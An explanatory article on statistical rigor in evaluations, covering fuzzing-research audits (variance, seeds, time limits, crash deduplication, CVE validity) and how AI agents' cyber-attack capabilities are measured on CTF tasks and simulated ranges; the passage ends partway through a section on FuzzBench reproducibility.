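# Statistical rigor in AI cyber capability evaluations: lessons from fuzzing research

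## Fuzzing, AI hacking tests and the statistics both need

Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, is a way to find software bugs by running a program on many randomly generated or altered inputs and watching for failures. *SoK* (2024), by Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, reports that Google continuously runs fuzzing tools, called fuzzers, on more than 1,200 open-source projects, and that the makers of web browsers and the Linux kernel use them routinely in development. In the last few years, AI systems built on large language models have also begun to look for vulnerabilities and break into computers, sometimes without human help.

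The two kinds of tool work very differently, but both depend on chance, and the only way to find out how good either one is is to run it and count its successes. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef et al., 2018) examined the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every one.

### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer starts from one or more seed inputs. For a program that converts images, a seed might be a small valid image file, or even an empty file. The fuzzer picks a seed, mutates it (by flipping some bits, for example), runs the program on the result and records what happened. If the program did something new, the fuzzer adds the mutated input to a queue of inputs to mutate later. It repeats this process until it reaches a set goal or runs out of time.

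How much a fuzzer records determines which behavior counts as new. A "black box" fuzzer records only whether the program crashed. A "grey box" fuzzer also records which branches of the code each input triggered, and keeps the inputs that reached new ones. AFL popularized this approach. The feedback matters because many programs reject a malformed file within their first few checks. When a mutated input happens to pass a check, the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further.

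A fuzzer looks for crashes, which often mark errors that an attacker could exploit. It saves the input that triggered each crash, so a developer can replay the failure and look for the cause. Crashes are different from bugs, however, because one bug can produce many crashing files. For example, if a program copies data into a space too small for it, any input that is long enough may crash it.

Two runs of the same fuzzer on the same program, with the same seeds and time limit, will differ because the mutations are random and their effects compound. One run may find an input in its first hour that reaches a new part of the program, and every later mutation of that input builds on this progress. The other run may take ten hours to find such an input, or never find one. Schloegel and colleagues list further causes: the order in which the operating system schedules processes, calls inside the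 program to the clock or to random-number functions, and files that several processes share.

### How testers measure AI hacking

A language model on its own only produces text. To find out whether it can hack, testers put it in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and a loop for acting; model and scaffold together make an agent. The model reads a description of the goal, writes a command, reads the output and writes the next command. This continues until the agent succeeds or uses up its token budget, the cap on how much text it may read and produce. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.)

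The simplest test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, which comes from competitions and courses for human security specialists. The task's designer hides a secret string, the flag, in a vulnerable target. An agent passes by submitting the flag, so scoring needs no judgement. Tasks cover cryptography, forensics, web attacks and much else. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reports results at four levels of difficulty, from "technical non-expert" to "expert", in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, doubt that such tasks represent penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's systems to find weak points. Practitioners often start inside a network and chain small weaknesses together, whereas all but two of the testbeds that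 Happe and Cito reviewed set the agent against a single machine.

In a CTF task, somebody has planted the flaw or chosen a known one. In a test of vulnerability discovery, the agent gets real software or a real device and has to find a weakness itself, and often to write an exploit, the code or input that takes advantage of it. FrontierCyber, a set of such challenges that the security company Irregular describes in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives models concrete security objectives on real software and hardware. Of the tests given to agents, these are the closest to a fuzzer's job. As with fuzzing, when no answer key exists, somebody must decide which findings are real and which are duplicates.

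A cyber range is a simulated network for testing a whole attack. In AISI's range "The Last Ones", the agent starts with access to a simulated corporate network and must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. The steps include reconnaissance, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes giving the agent a standard scaffold, the attack tools of Kali Linux (an operating system for security testing) and up to 100 million tokens per run. The earlier record is compressed so that a long run still fits in the model's working memory. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, so a failed run can still earn partial credit. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. AISI's ranges have had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

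AI agent runs also vary. At each step the model picks the next token at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. Runs can differ even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the likeliest token, because hardware rounding and the way servers batch requests can change which of two closely matched tokens ranks first. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation by running a set of 500 software-repair tasks ten times with each of twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, for 60,000 runs in all. Under identical settings, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature zero did not narrow the gap. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the small early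 difference grew into a different strategy, much as one lucky mutation can change which parts of a program a fuzzer explores.

The test setup also makes results vary. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, point to slow responses, rate limits, timeouts, and scoring rules that accept approximate answers. Hacking adds another source of randomness because real exploits may work only some of the time. Happe and Cito give the example of EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows that often fails and can crash the target, leaving it unusable for the next step.

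This variation may help an attacker who can retry. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of its tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. A report could present any of these three figures as the agent's success rate.

Results like these now affect whether and how a company releases a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after testing an upcoming model, Astra, it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. Under the company's rules, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had concluded, in *Path to Astra*, that the model met the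 threshold. As its *Safety overview* describes, it released Astra two days later with stronger protections. OpenAI had said it would limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### What a few runs can show

Someone testing a fuzzer or an agent uses the results of a few random runs to learn about the tool itself. For an agent on one task, the tester wants to know the true success rate, which is the share of runs that would succeed if they could be repeated forever under the same settings. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but its true success rate could be higher or lower than 30%.

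The likely error in the observed figure depends on the variance, the average squared distance of the results from their mean. Suppose two fuzzers each average 20 crashes per run over three runs, one finding 19, 20 and 21 and the other 5, 15 and 40. The variances are about 0.7 and 217, so a single run is a fair estimate of the first fuzzer's average but a very poor one of the second's. For pass-or-fail results, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Over n runs, the observed rate typically misses the true one by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. With 3 successes in 10 runs, that is about 14 percentage points.

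A confidence interval turns this into a range. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. Greenland, Senn and colleagues explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016) that the 95% applies to the method over many valid uses, not to any single interval. The Wilson method, which works well with small samples, calculates a standard error for each possible true rate and keeps the rates that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval is roughly 11% to 60%. For 30 in 100, it is 22% to 40%, so ten times as many attempts give a range a little over a third as wide.

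If no run succeeds, the arithmetic is simpler. A tool with true success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the upper limit that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for side effects not seen in small medical trials. After ten failures in ten runs, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. Above about thirty runs, the limit is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After a hundred failures in a hundred runs, the true rate could therefore still be about 3%. Another medical paper, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, raises the question of how thorough the detection methods were when no events are recorded.

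Comparing two tools requires a significance test. Suppose agent A solves a task in 7 of 10 runs and agent B in 3 of 10. The p-value is how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the agents did not differ. Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.18 here. By convention, researchers call a result significant at 0.05 or below, so this gap of 40 percentage points is far from significant. The data are consistent with a large difference, so the result does not show that the agents are equal, and 0.18 is not the probability that they are. Such misreadings are very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found them even among people with advanced statistical training.

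Klees and colleagues recommend the Mann–Whitney U test for counts, such as crashes per run. The test compares runs by rank, so the results do not need to follow a bell curve.

A p-value depends on the number of runs as well as the size of the difference, so with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes significant. Researchers therefore report the effect size separately. For agents A and B, the effect size is the 40-point difference. For fuzzers, one common measure is the Vargha–Delaney statistic, the probability that a random run of one fuzzer beats a random run of the other, with 0.5 meaning no difference. If one fuzzer finds 5, 7 and 9 crashes and the other finds 4, 6 and 8, the first wins six of the nine possible pairings, so the statistic is 0.67. Three runs each are too few to establish much, because the exact Mann–Whitney p-value would be 0.10 even if the first fuzzer won all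 nine pairings.

That is a failure of statistical power, the probability that an experiment detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Suppose A's true success rate is 70% and B's is 30%. Ten runs of each will give a significant result by Fisher's test only about 24% of the time, so about three in four such experiments would miss a difference that any user would notice. Reaching 80% power, the usual target, takes close to thirty runs of each. Small differences require far larger samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example where detecting a gap of 3 percentage points between two models with 80% power takes 969 questions.

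### More runs or more tasks

Most AI evaluations use many tasks, and the choice of tasks adds its own uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, model B gets 52 right, and each model always gives the same answers. Repeating the test would produce the same scores, but they don't establish that B is better, because a different and equally good set of 100 questions would typically change a model's score by about 5 points.

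Miller combines the two uncertainties in one formula. With n tasks and K runs on each, the variance of the average score is (T + R/K)/n, where T is the variance in success rate between tasks and R is the average variance between runs on the same task. Extra runs per task shrink only the R part. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, T is 1/12 and R is 1/6. Running each task four times instead of once then halves the variance, and even unlimited runs would remove only two-thirds of it. Extra tasks shrink both parts, so a tester with a fixed number of runs should spread them over as many tasks as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with 400 runs and T five times R, using 100 tasks with four runs each gives a standard error 68% lower than using ten tasks with forty runs each.

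Those 400 results are not independent observations, because runs on the same task share its peculiarities. Miller found that accounting for such grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test where several questions concern the same passage.

Two models are easier to compare task by task on the same tasks, because the difficulty common to both cancels out. Wang found that after this pairing, results usually vary more between runs than between tasks, so repeated runs help more than the single-model formula suggests. On a test of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging over repeated runs together cut the smallest statistically significant gap from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

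How much the choice of tasks matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that an agent can break into one particular network, the task is fixed and only the variation between runs matters. Ten runs on The Last Ones give an interval of 11% to 60% for that network, but for a claim about company networks in general, they are a sample of only one network.

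## The 2018 audit of 32 fuzzing papers

Most fuzzing research papers claim that a new fuzzer beats an older one. Klees and colleagues examined whether the experiments behind such claims could support them. They started from ten high-impact papers, followed citations in both directions and searched by keyword to collect 32 papers published between 2012 and 2018. For each paper, they recorded the programs fuzzed, the older fuzzer used for comparison, the number of runs, any mention of variance, the method of mapping crashes to bugs, the seeds and the time limit.

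Seventeen of the 32 papers did not report the number of runs, which Klees and colleagues took to mean one run each. Of the 15 that reported several runs, three gave confidence intervals and 12 gave no indication of how much results varied between runs. None used a statistical test, according to *Fuzzing and how to evaluate it*, a talk by Hicks (2020), who co-wrote the audit.

A weak experiment can still reach a correct conclusion, so the team used more than 50,000 CPU hours (hours of work by one processor) to test whether these flaws could change a result. They compared AFL, the baseline in 14 of the papers, in detail with AFLFast, a modified AFL from 2016, but did not rerun the experiments in the 32 papers.

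AFL and AFLFast differ in how many mutations they make of each queued input. AFL often makes about 80,000, which takes roughly a minute. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury observed in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* that most of these mutations exercise the same few paths through the program, such as the one that rejects invalid files. Their fuzzer, AFLFast, makes only a few mutations the first time it picks an input and exponentially more each time it picks that input again, up to a limit. It also makes fewer mutations of inputs whose paths it has already exercised often. They reported that AFLFast found at least ten times as many "unique crashes" as AFL, and three vulnerabilities that AFL missed in eight 24-hour runs.

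Klees and colleagues ran both fuzzers on five programs. Three of them, nm, objdump and cxxfilt, are small tools for inspecting compiled code and came from AFLFast's original evaluation. The other two, the image converter gif2png and the video program FFmpeg, came from other fuzzing papers. Each run lasted 24 hours, and most configurations got at least 30 runs. The team counted "unique" crashes by AFL's own rule, which their later experiments discredited.

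### Single runs and averages

On nm, the median number of crashes found over 30 runs was 1,239 for AFLFast and 448 for AFL. But one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashes and one AFLFast run found about 800, so anyone who saw only those two runs would have concluded that AFL was better.

That pair was unlucky. Klees and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for nm, which, with 30 runs of each fuzzer, is possible only if AFLFast won at least 97% of the 900 possible pairings. Most people who ran each fuzzer once on nm would therefore have picked the right winner. The FFmpeg results are more worrying. The median crash counts were 382.5 for AFL and 369.5 for AFLFast, with a p-value of 0.379, so 30 runs of each were not enough to distinguish the two. But a single run of each would almost always have produced an apparent winner, possibly by a wide margin, since AFL's best run found 550 crashes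 and AFLFast's worst found 150.

Hicks argues that the millions of inputs a fuzzer tries in a day are not independent, because each depends on what the fuzzer found earlier in the run. A whole run therefore counts as one random sample, and the number of inputs in it is not a reason to expect luck to even out.

Averages over several runs can also mislead. Hicks imagines two dice, one that rolls 6, 6, 1, 1, 6 and one that rolls 4 five times. Both means are 4, but the medians are 6 and 4, so the first die looks better only when medians are compared. In the real experiments, AFLFast's median on gif2png was 51 crashes and AFL's was 39, a lead of about 30%. The Mann–Whitney test gave a p-value of 0.068, so even thirty 24-hour runs of each fuzzer did not establish a difference.

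Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues (2021), in *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!*, objected that the 2018 advice rested on a small set of programs, so they tested it on a larger one. They spent over 280,000 CPU hours running eight fuzzers and configurations, all based on AFL, on up to 42 programs with one known bug each. The number of runs still affected how the fuzzers ranked. After ten runs per program, a fuzzer called AFL++ was slightly ahead of AFL and another variant, FairFuzz, and both were clearly ahead of AFLFast. After 30 runs, AFL++ had pulled ahead and the other three were about level.

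### Seeds, time limits and target programs

Thirty of the 32 papers started their fuzzers from non-empty seeds, and 19 of those gave no details of what the seeds were or where they came from. The usual advice is to pick a small valid file, which gets the fuzzer past the program's early checks. Two papers, including the AFLFast paper, used an empty file. Their authors told Klees and colleagues that an empty file removes a variable from the experiment.

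The team repeated part of the comparison with one valid seed for each program. The seed for nm and objdump was a compiled "hello world" program, and the seed for FFmpeg was a short video made with FFmpeg's own tools. The seed for cxxfilt was 16 random characters of the kind that appear in the names it decodes. The table gives the median number of "unique" crashes after 24 hours.

| Program | AFL, empty seed | AFLFast, empty seed | AFL, valid seed | AFLFast, valid seed |
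|---|---|---|---|---|
| nm | 448 | 1,239 | 23 | 24 |
| objdump | 6.5 | 29 | 5 | 6 |
| cxxfilt | 540.5 | 1,400 | 572.5 | 1,364 |
| FFmpeg | 382.5 | 369.5 | 102 | 129 |

AFLFast's large lead on nm disappeared with the valid seed (the p-value for 24 against 23 is 0.83). On FFmpeg, the valid seed instead gave AFLFast a narrow but statistically significant lead. On objdump with the valid seed, AFLFast's lead of a single crash was significant at the 0.01 level, which shows why a p-value needs to be reported with an effect size.

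Two valid seeds can also give very different results. AFL and AFLFast each found around 100 crashes in FFmpeg when started from a video the team had made, but fewer than five when started from a video in FFmpeg's sample collection. The team also ran AFL without coverage feedback, which makes it a black-box fuzzer. This version found no crashes in FFmpeg from the empty file but about 5,000 from the team's video, far more than either of the more sophisticated fuzzers.

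Klees and colleagues concluded that an evaluation should describe its seeds and try several, including the empty file. Paaßen and colleagues agree that the choice of seeds matters, but their results give more support to the usual advice to start from sample inputs. For all eight fuzzers and configurations, sample inputs significantly beat the empty file on more programs than the reverse. With plain AFL, sample inputs did significantly better on 12 programs and the empty file on 6, although AFL also found five bugs from the empty file that it never found from the samples. Paaßen and colleagues measured how long a fuzzer took to find a known bug, whereas Klees and colleagues counted crashes.

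The time limit can change the winner too. With three sampled seeds on nm, AFLFast had a median of 4 crashes after six hours and AFL had none. After 24 hours AFL had 14 and AFLFast 8. Both differences were highly significant, so a researcher who stopped at six hours would have had excellent statistics for a ranking that reversed by the next day. (The introduction of the 2018 paper has the two fuzzers the wrong way round, and Trail of Bits' *How to Spot Good Fuzzing Research*, a security company's summary of the paper, repeats the slip. Hicks's slides confirm the order given here.)

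Such reversals happen because bugs are often concentrated in particular parts of a program, and a fuzzer can't find them until it reaches those parts. On gif2png, AFL's median was zero after 13 hours and 40 after 20 hours. Trials lasted five or six hours in seven of the surveyed papers and 24 hours in ten, mostly without a stated reason.

Klees and colleagues recommend running each fuzzing trial for at least 24 hours, partly because a 24-hour run also shows the six-hour result. Hicks admits there are no great principles for choosing that number. Paaßen and colleagues found that time limits below eight hours could lead to false conclusions on the programs they tested. If computing time is short, they advise adding more runs before making runs longer.

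The choice of programs affects how far a result generalizes. The surveyed papers used a median of seven real programs, usually without arguing that these represented a larger set. Few papers shared targets, and those that did used different versions, which makes their results hard to compare. When started from the empty seed, AFLFast was significantly better on the three programs from its original evaluation but not on the two from other sources. Paaßen and colleagues found that even random subsets of 35 of their 42 programs could give a substantially different ranking of fuzzers from the full set.

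### Two ways to count "unique" crashes

All the numbers so far are counts of crashes, but people use fuzzers to find bugs. Fuzzers produce far too many crashing files to investigate by hand, so researchers de-duplicate them with automatic rules, grouping those that seem to come from the same bug. The two most popular rules each appeared in seven of the 32 papers.

AFL's rule for identifying unique crashes uses coverage profiles. Before fuzzing a program, AFL inserts a few instructions at every branch point to record each jump from one block of code to the next, called an edge. An input that takes the program through blocks A, B, C, D and E produces the edges AB, BC, CD and DE. An input that goes through the same blocks in the order A, B, D, C, E produces AB, BD, DC and CE, so AFL can distinguish the two inputs. AFL counts a crash as unique if it has an edge that no earlier crash had, or if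 it lacks an edge that every earlier crash had.

This rule's weakness is that it also counts edges unrelated to the bug. Klees and colleagues describe a program that takes one branch if its input starts with the letter "a" and another if it doesn't. Both branches call the same function, which always crashes, so AFL reports two unique crashes for a single bug.

The other rule uses stack hashes, which *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey of the field, describes as one of the oldest and most widely used methods. While a program runs, the computer keeps a list of the functions in progress, called the call stack, with the most recent at the top. After a crash, a tool converts the top few entries (usually three to five) into a short code, the hash, and treats all crashes with the same hash as one bug.

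This works only if those entries identify the bug. Suppose two functions, "f" and "g", both call "format", which damages a piece of text and passes it to "prepare". The "prepare" function passes the text to "output", where the program crashes.

- If the tool keeps three entries, it sees "output", "prepare" and "format" whichever function made the call, and correctly reports one bug.
- If it keeps five, it also sees "f" or "g", and reports two bugs where there is one.
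- If it keeps only two, it sees just "output" and "prepare". Should some other faulty function also pass damaged text to "prepare", the tool would merge the two bugs and discard one as a duplicate.

The right number of entries therefore depends on the bug, which the tool does not know in advance.

The designer of AFL had considered stack hashes and rejected them. AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, which describes the original AFL, says they can cause "extreme crash count inflation" when a program can reach the same fault by many routes. It says coverage profiles also inflate the count somewhat early in a run, but that this effect should be strongly self-limiting.

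### Nine fixes for 57,142 crashes

To check either rule, researchers need ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which bugs exist. Klees and colleagues got it from the history of cxxfilt. Its developers had spent years repairing the program since the version the team fuzzed, and each repair could serve as a test. An input that crashes the program before a repair but not after it was probably triggering the repaired bug. Two inputs that stop crashing the program at the same repair belong to the same bug.

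The team built 812 versions of cxxfilt, one for each change to the relevant source files, and ran all 57,142 "unique" crashing inputs on every version. A change might stop a crash without fixing the error, by rearranging the program's memory. The team therefore compiled each version with tools that detect memory errors and other undefined behavior as they happen, and counted any report from those tools as a crash. A single change might also fix several bugs at once, so the team read every change that had stopped a crash and split one of them, a batch of updates imported from a related project, into five separate fixes.

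Nine fixes accounted for 57,040 of the inputs. Another 98 still crashed the newest version, and four stopped causing crashes after changes that did not seem to explain why.

Three of the nine bugs produced 98% of the crashes and turned up in every run, while one bug produced only two crashes across all runs. A fuzzer could therefore find thousands of extra crashes without finding another bug. On cxxfilt, AFLFast found far more crashes per run than AFL (p about 10⁻¹⁰) but only slightly more bugs, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.066).

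Klees and colleagues reported that deduplicating by coverage profile left 6,339 crashes per bug. A user would see a lower ratio, because that figure pools dozens of runs and AFL removes duplicates only within a run, so the same kind of crash can be counted again in each one. A typical AFL run on cxxfilt had about 540 "unique" crashes, and every run found between three and eight bugs, or roughly 70 to 180 crashes per bug. AFLFast had about 1,400 crashes in a typical run, or 175 to 470 per bug. Even at these lower ratios, the crash count is useless as an estimate of the number of bugs.

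Stack hashes did much better on the same inputs, contrary to what AFL's designer had expected. Using three stack entries per hash, the team got 595 hashes for the nine bugs, an average of about 66 per bug. One bug accounted for 362 of the hashes, while another had 568 crashing inputs that all shared one hash.

But the hashes also hid bugs, because about 16% of them matched crashes from more than one bug. The bug with only two crashes had two hashes, both shared with other bugs, so a researcher who kept one crash per hash could have discarded all evidence of it. Overcounting wastes developers' time, but a bug merged with another may go unrepaired. Rare bugs are the easiest to lose this way because they have so few crashes.

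Other researchers have tested de-duplication on different programs. In *Semantic crash bucketing*, Van Tonder, Kotheimer and Le Goues (2018) also used patches as ground truth and found that hundreds of supposedly unique crashes can come from one bug. However, they made their crashing inputs by mutating known ones instead of running a normal fuzzing campaign. In *GPTrace*, Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that groups crashes by hashing the whole call stack. It produced 1,213 groups for 50 known bugs in 14 programs.

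One program, xmllint, accounted for 825 of those groups but had only eight bugs. For two other programs, the tool's count was exactly right. Inflation thus depends heavily on the program, so dividing a crash count by cxxfilt's 66 is not a valid correction. The tool rarely merged different bugs, as expected when the hash includes the whole stack rather than just the top three entries. Herter and colleagues' own method, which uses a language model to judge how similar two crash reports are, sorted the same crashes into 75 groups.

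### The recommendations and their limits

Klees and colleagues ended with five recommendations for anyone evaluating a fuzzer:

- Run each fuzzer several times and compare the results with a statistical test.
- Use a range of target programs with known bugs.
- Measure performance by the known bugs found, not by coverage profiles or stack hashes.
- Try various seeds, including the empty file, and document them.
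- Run for at least 24 hours, or justify a shorter time, and plot performance over time.

"Evaluating Fuzz Testing" treats code coverage, the share of a program that a fuzzer executes, only as a secondary measure. Fourteen of the 32 papers used it. A fuzzer cannot find a bug in code it never runs, but the correlation between coverage and bugs found may be weak, and some fuzzers are designed to target a few suspicious places.

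The list gives no minimum number of runs, but the 30 that the team generally used became a standard. Trail of Bits put "at least 30 runs" in its checklist, and Paaßen and colleagues also treat 30 as the recommended number, though none of the eight later papers they reviewed had used that many.

The team also called for a benchmark that all fuzzing researchers could share. They thought seven programs were too few and suggested that about 25 might be better. They wanted part of the benchmark to change regularly so that nobody could tune a fuzzer to it. They had reason to worry, since simple techniques could already find all the bugs in LAVA-M, a popular set of programs with artificial bugs.

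"Evaluating Fuzz Testing" uses the Mann–Whitney test, on the advice of earlier work on randomized software testing, but considers permutation and bootstrap tests viable too. A permutation test shuffles the results between two fuzzers many times and checks how often the shuffled gap is as large as the real one. A bootstrap test draws new samples from the observed runs to estimate how much the result could vary. The paper leaves open which of the three tests suits fuzzing best.

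The 2018 audit did not claim that its five programs represented software in general, and it had ground truth for only one of them. Even for that program, the count of nine bugs depends on the definition of a bug. Someone else might split or merge some of the fixes, but no reasonable definition would raise the count to thousands.

The auditors also did not show that AFLFast was a failure. With the empty seed and the original three programs, their results roughly matched those in the 2016 paper. Their wider tests weakened the claim that AFLFast is better in general, at least for the versions they used, and AFL had by then absorbed some of AFLFast's ideas. The audit gives reasons to doubt the evidence in the other 31 papers but does not estimate how many reached a wrong conclusion.

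The most serious limitation is that the authors' own experiments on variance, seeds and time limits all counted "unique" crashes rather than bugs. The authors acknowledge that the differences might have been less stark, or possibly greater, had they counted bugs. On nm, for example, the reversal between six and 24 hours involved at most 14 crashes in a typical run, and the authors did not trace those to bugs. If all of them came from one bug, neither fuzzer was ahead at 24 hours by the measure the authors recommend. They argue that counting bugs makes repeated runs more important, because it is harder to tell apart two fuzzers that find five bugs and four than two that find 1,200 crashes and 400.

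## Did the guidelines work? 150 later papers and one experiment run nine times

The advice from Klees and colleagues soon became the best-known guide to testing a fuzzer. To find out how far researchers followed it, Schloegel and colleagues searched seven leading security and software engineering conferences for fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023. They found 289, picked 150 at random and read the evaluation in each.

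Some practices had improved since the 2018 audit. More than half of the earlier papers omitted the number of runs, compared with 21 of the 150 later ones. The share of papers with a 24-hour experiment rose from just under a third to 56%, and the share with a statistical test rose from zero to 37%. These comparisons are rough because the two surveys chose their papers differently.

Most papers still fell well short of the advice. 63% used no statistical test, 73% gave no measure of uncertainty, and 55% had at least one experiment with fewer than ten runs. Half did not disclose their seed files. The papers used 753 different target programs, 576 of which appeared in only one paper, so readers could rarely compare results across papers. Eight papers divided computing resources unfairly, and one of them gave the new fuzzer twice as many processor cores as its rivals.

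In 22 papers (15%), researchers applied the Mann–Whitney U test to five runs or fewer, which is too little data for the test.

### Why three runs are never enough

The Mann–Whitney test uses only how the runs rank against each other. If the two fuzzers were equally good, every way of dividing the ranks between them would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of those divisions that are at least as lopsided as the actual result.

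Schloegel and colleagues give an example in which one fuzzer's coverage over three runs is 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002, and another's is 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. That gap is unlikely to be luck. But there are only 20 ways to divide six ranks between two fuzzers with three runs each, and in two of them all of one fuzzer's runs beat all of the other's. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. No result can be more lopsided, so three runs per fuzzer can never give a p-value below 0.05, however much better one fuzzer is.

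With four runs of each fuzzer, there are 70 ways to divide the eight ranks between the two fuzzers. In only two of them does every run of one fuzzer beat every run of the other, so that result has a p-value of about 0.03. With five runs each, the better fuzzer has to win at least 23 of the 25 pairings between runs to reach significance. With ten runs each, it has to win at least 77 of the 100.

Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs, or calculating beforehand how many the experiment needs. They also prefer permutation or bootstrap tests to Mann–Whitney, but changing the test would not make up for having only three runs per fuzzer. A permutation test shuffles the same six results in the same 20 ways, so its p-value can't fall below 0.10 either. A bootstrap test can produce a smaller p-value, but only by resampling the same three values for each fuzzer.

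Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. On average, the surveyed papers compared their fuzzer with 3.2 others on 8.9 programs, or about 28 comparisons. If all the fuzzers were equally good, a test at the 5% level would still give one or two significant results by chance. Schloegel and colleagues suggest first testing whether any of the fuzzers differ on a program and, if they do, using a second test designed for many comparisons to identify which ones.

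### What became of 339 CVEs

Authors often support their claims with previously unknown bugs that their fuzzer found in real software. The usual evidence is a CVE, a public identifier for a reported vulnerability. Of the 150 papers, 59 claimed at least one CVE, 662 in total. Schloegel and colleagues picked 35 of these papers at random and looked up all 339 CVEs those papers claimed.

| Outcome | CVEs | Share |
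|---|---|---|
| Valid, and fixed or at least acknowledged by the developers | 145 | 43% |
| Reserved, with no public details | 88 | 26% |
| Ignored by the developers | 69 | 20% |
| Invalid (for example, a duplicate or not a bug) | 37 | 11% |

The 57% includes reserved CVEs that Schloegel and colleagues could not check, so it is not the share that were false. Without the reserved ones, 58% were valid. Developers also ignored some real faults that they considered harmless, such as memory leaks in an assembler, a tool that runs briefly and isn't exposed to outside attackers. In 14 cases the project was long abandoned or had hardly any users.

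The problem was concentrated in 17 of the 35 papers. These claimed 272 CVEs, or 16 each on average, and only 29% of those were valid and acknowledged. The other 18 papers claimed only 67 CVEs between them, and developers had fixed them all. Schloegel and colleagues blame the pressure to show real-world impact, which leads researchers to collect as many CVEs as they can. Researchers can request a CVE without the developers' agreement, so a paper's CVE count depends partly on how many they requested.

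Like a crash count, a CVE count can also include the same bug several times. The 2020 paper on the fuzzer MemLock listed 26 CVEs, but six of them described a single bug in mjs, a small JavaScript engine, and the mjs maintainers never acknowledged the bug.

### Rerunning published fuzzers

Schloegel and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of eight papers, including the one on MemLock, and could not fully support the claims of any of them. They had chosen papers whose experiments caught their attention during the survey, so we can't infer how often fuzzing papers fail in general. The eight cases are more useful as examples of how an evaluation can go wrong.

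MemLock looks for inputs that make a program run out of memory. Like AFL, it keeps inputs that reach new code, but it also keeps inputs that use more memory, for instance by nesting function calls more deeply. It found significantly more "unique" crashes than AFL. But Schloegel and colleagues traced the crashes in three programs to their causes and showed that AFL had found four bugs and MemLock three. A difference of one bug doesn't show that AFL is better, but the bug counts don't support the claim that MemLock is better either. By favoring deeper calls, MemLock may have collected many versions of the same crash.

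The MemLock experiment on one program, flex, also used a reduced limit on the memory available for function calls, which the paper didn't mention. Schloegel and colleagues ran the experiment with and without the reduced limit, and MemLock found the claimed crashes only with it.

DARWIN, a fuzzer whose paper won a distinguished paper award in 2023, learns during a run which kinds of mutation to use more often. The paper reported that DARWIN had the highest median coverage on 15 of 19 programs. In the reproduction, it did so on only 4 of 18. Schloegel and colleagues then built a version that changed its mix of mutations at random instead of learning, and found no significant difference between the two. The learning may still help a little. The original paper compared DARWIN only with other fuzzers, so readers could not tell whether any gain came from the learning or from some other change to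 the fuzzer.

The problem with FishFuzz (2023) was how it measured coverage. Fuzzing researchers often compile a program with extra code that detects memory errors. The FishFuzz fuzzer counted branches in this extra code as well as in the program itself, and kept inputs that reached new ones. The other fuzzers ignored the extra branches and discarded inputs that reached nothing else new. The paper then included the extra branches when it measured every fuzzer's coverage. When Schloegel and colleagues ran each fuzzer ten times on cxxfilt, a version of FishFuzz led AFL++ by 8.44% with the extra branches counted and by 1.69% without them.

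More runs would not have revealed this error. Repetition makes an average more precise, but it does not remove a bias toward one fuzzer that is present in every run.

### The same comparison, nine times

To make fair comparisons easier, Google developed FuzzBench, a free service that runs fuzzers on a common set of open-source programs and follows much of the 2018 advice. According to *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (2023), a typical experiment runs each of ten fuzzers about 20 times on each of 20 programs. Each run lasts 23 hours, so the experiment takes about 92,000 CPU hours. Few academic groups could run experiments this large themselves, and by 2023 the service had carried out more than 900.

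In *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, Zhang, Malmain and colleagues used the service's archive to check whether an experiment of this size gives the same result when repeated. They found nine experiments from April to June 2021 that had compared the same versions of 11 fuzzers on the same 22 programs. Each was meant to run every fuzzer 20 times on every program, but the service did not always complete the runs. The nine experiments together had between 106 and 154 runs for each pair of fuzzer and program.

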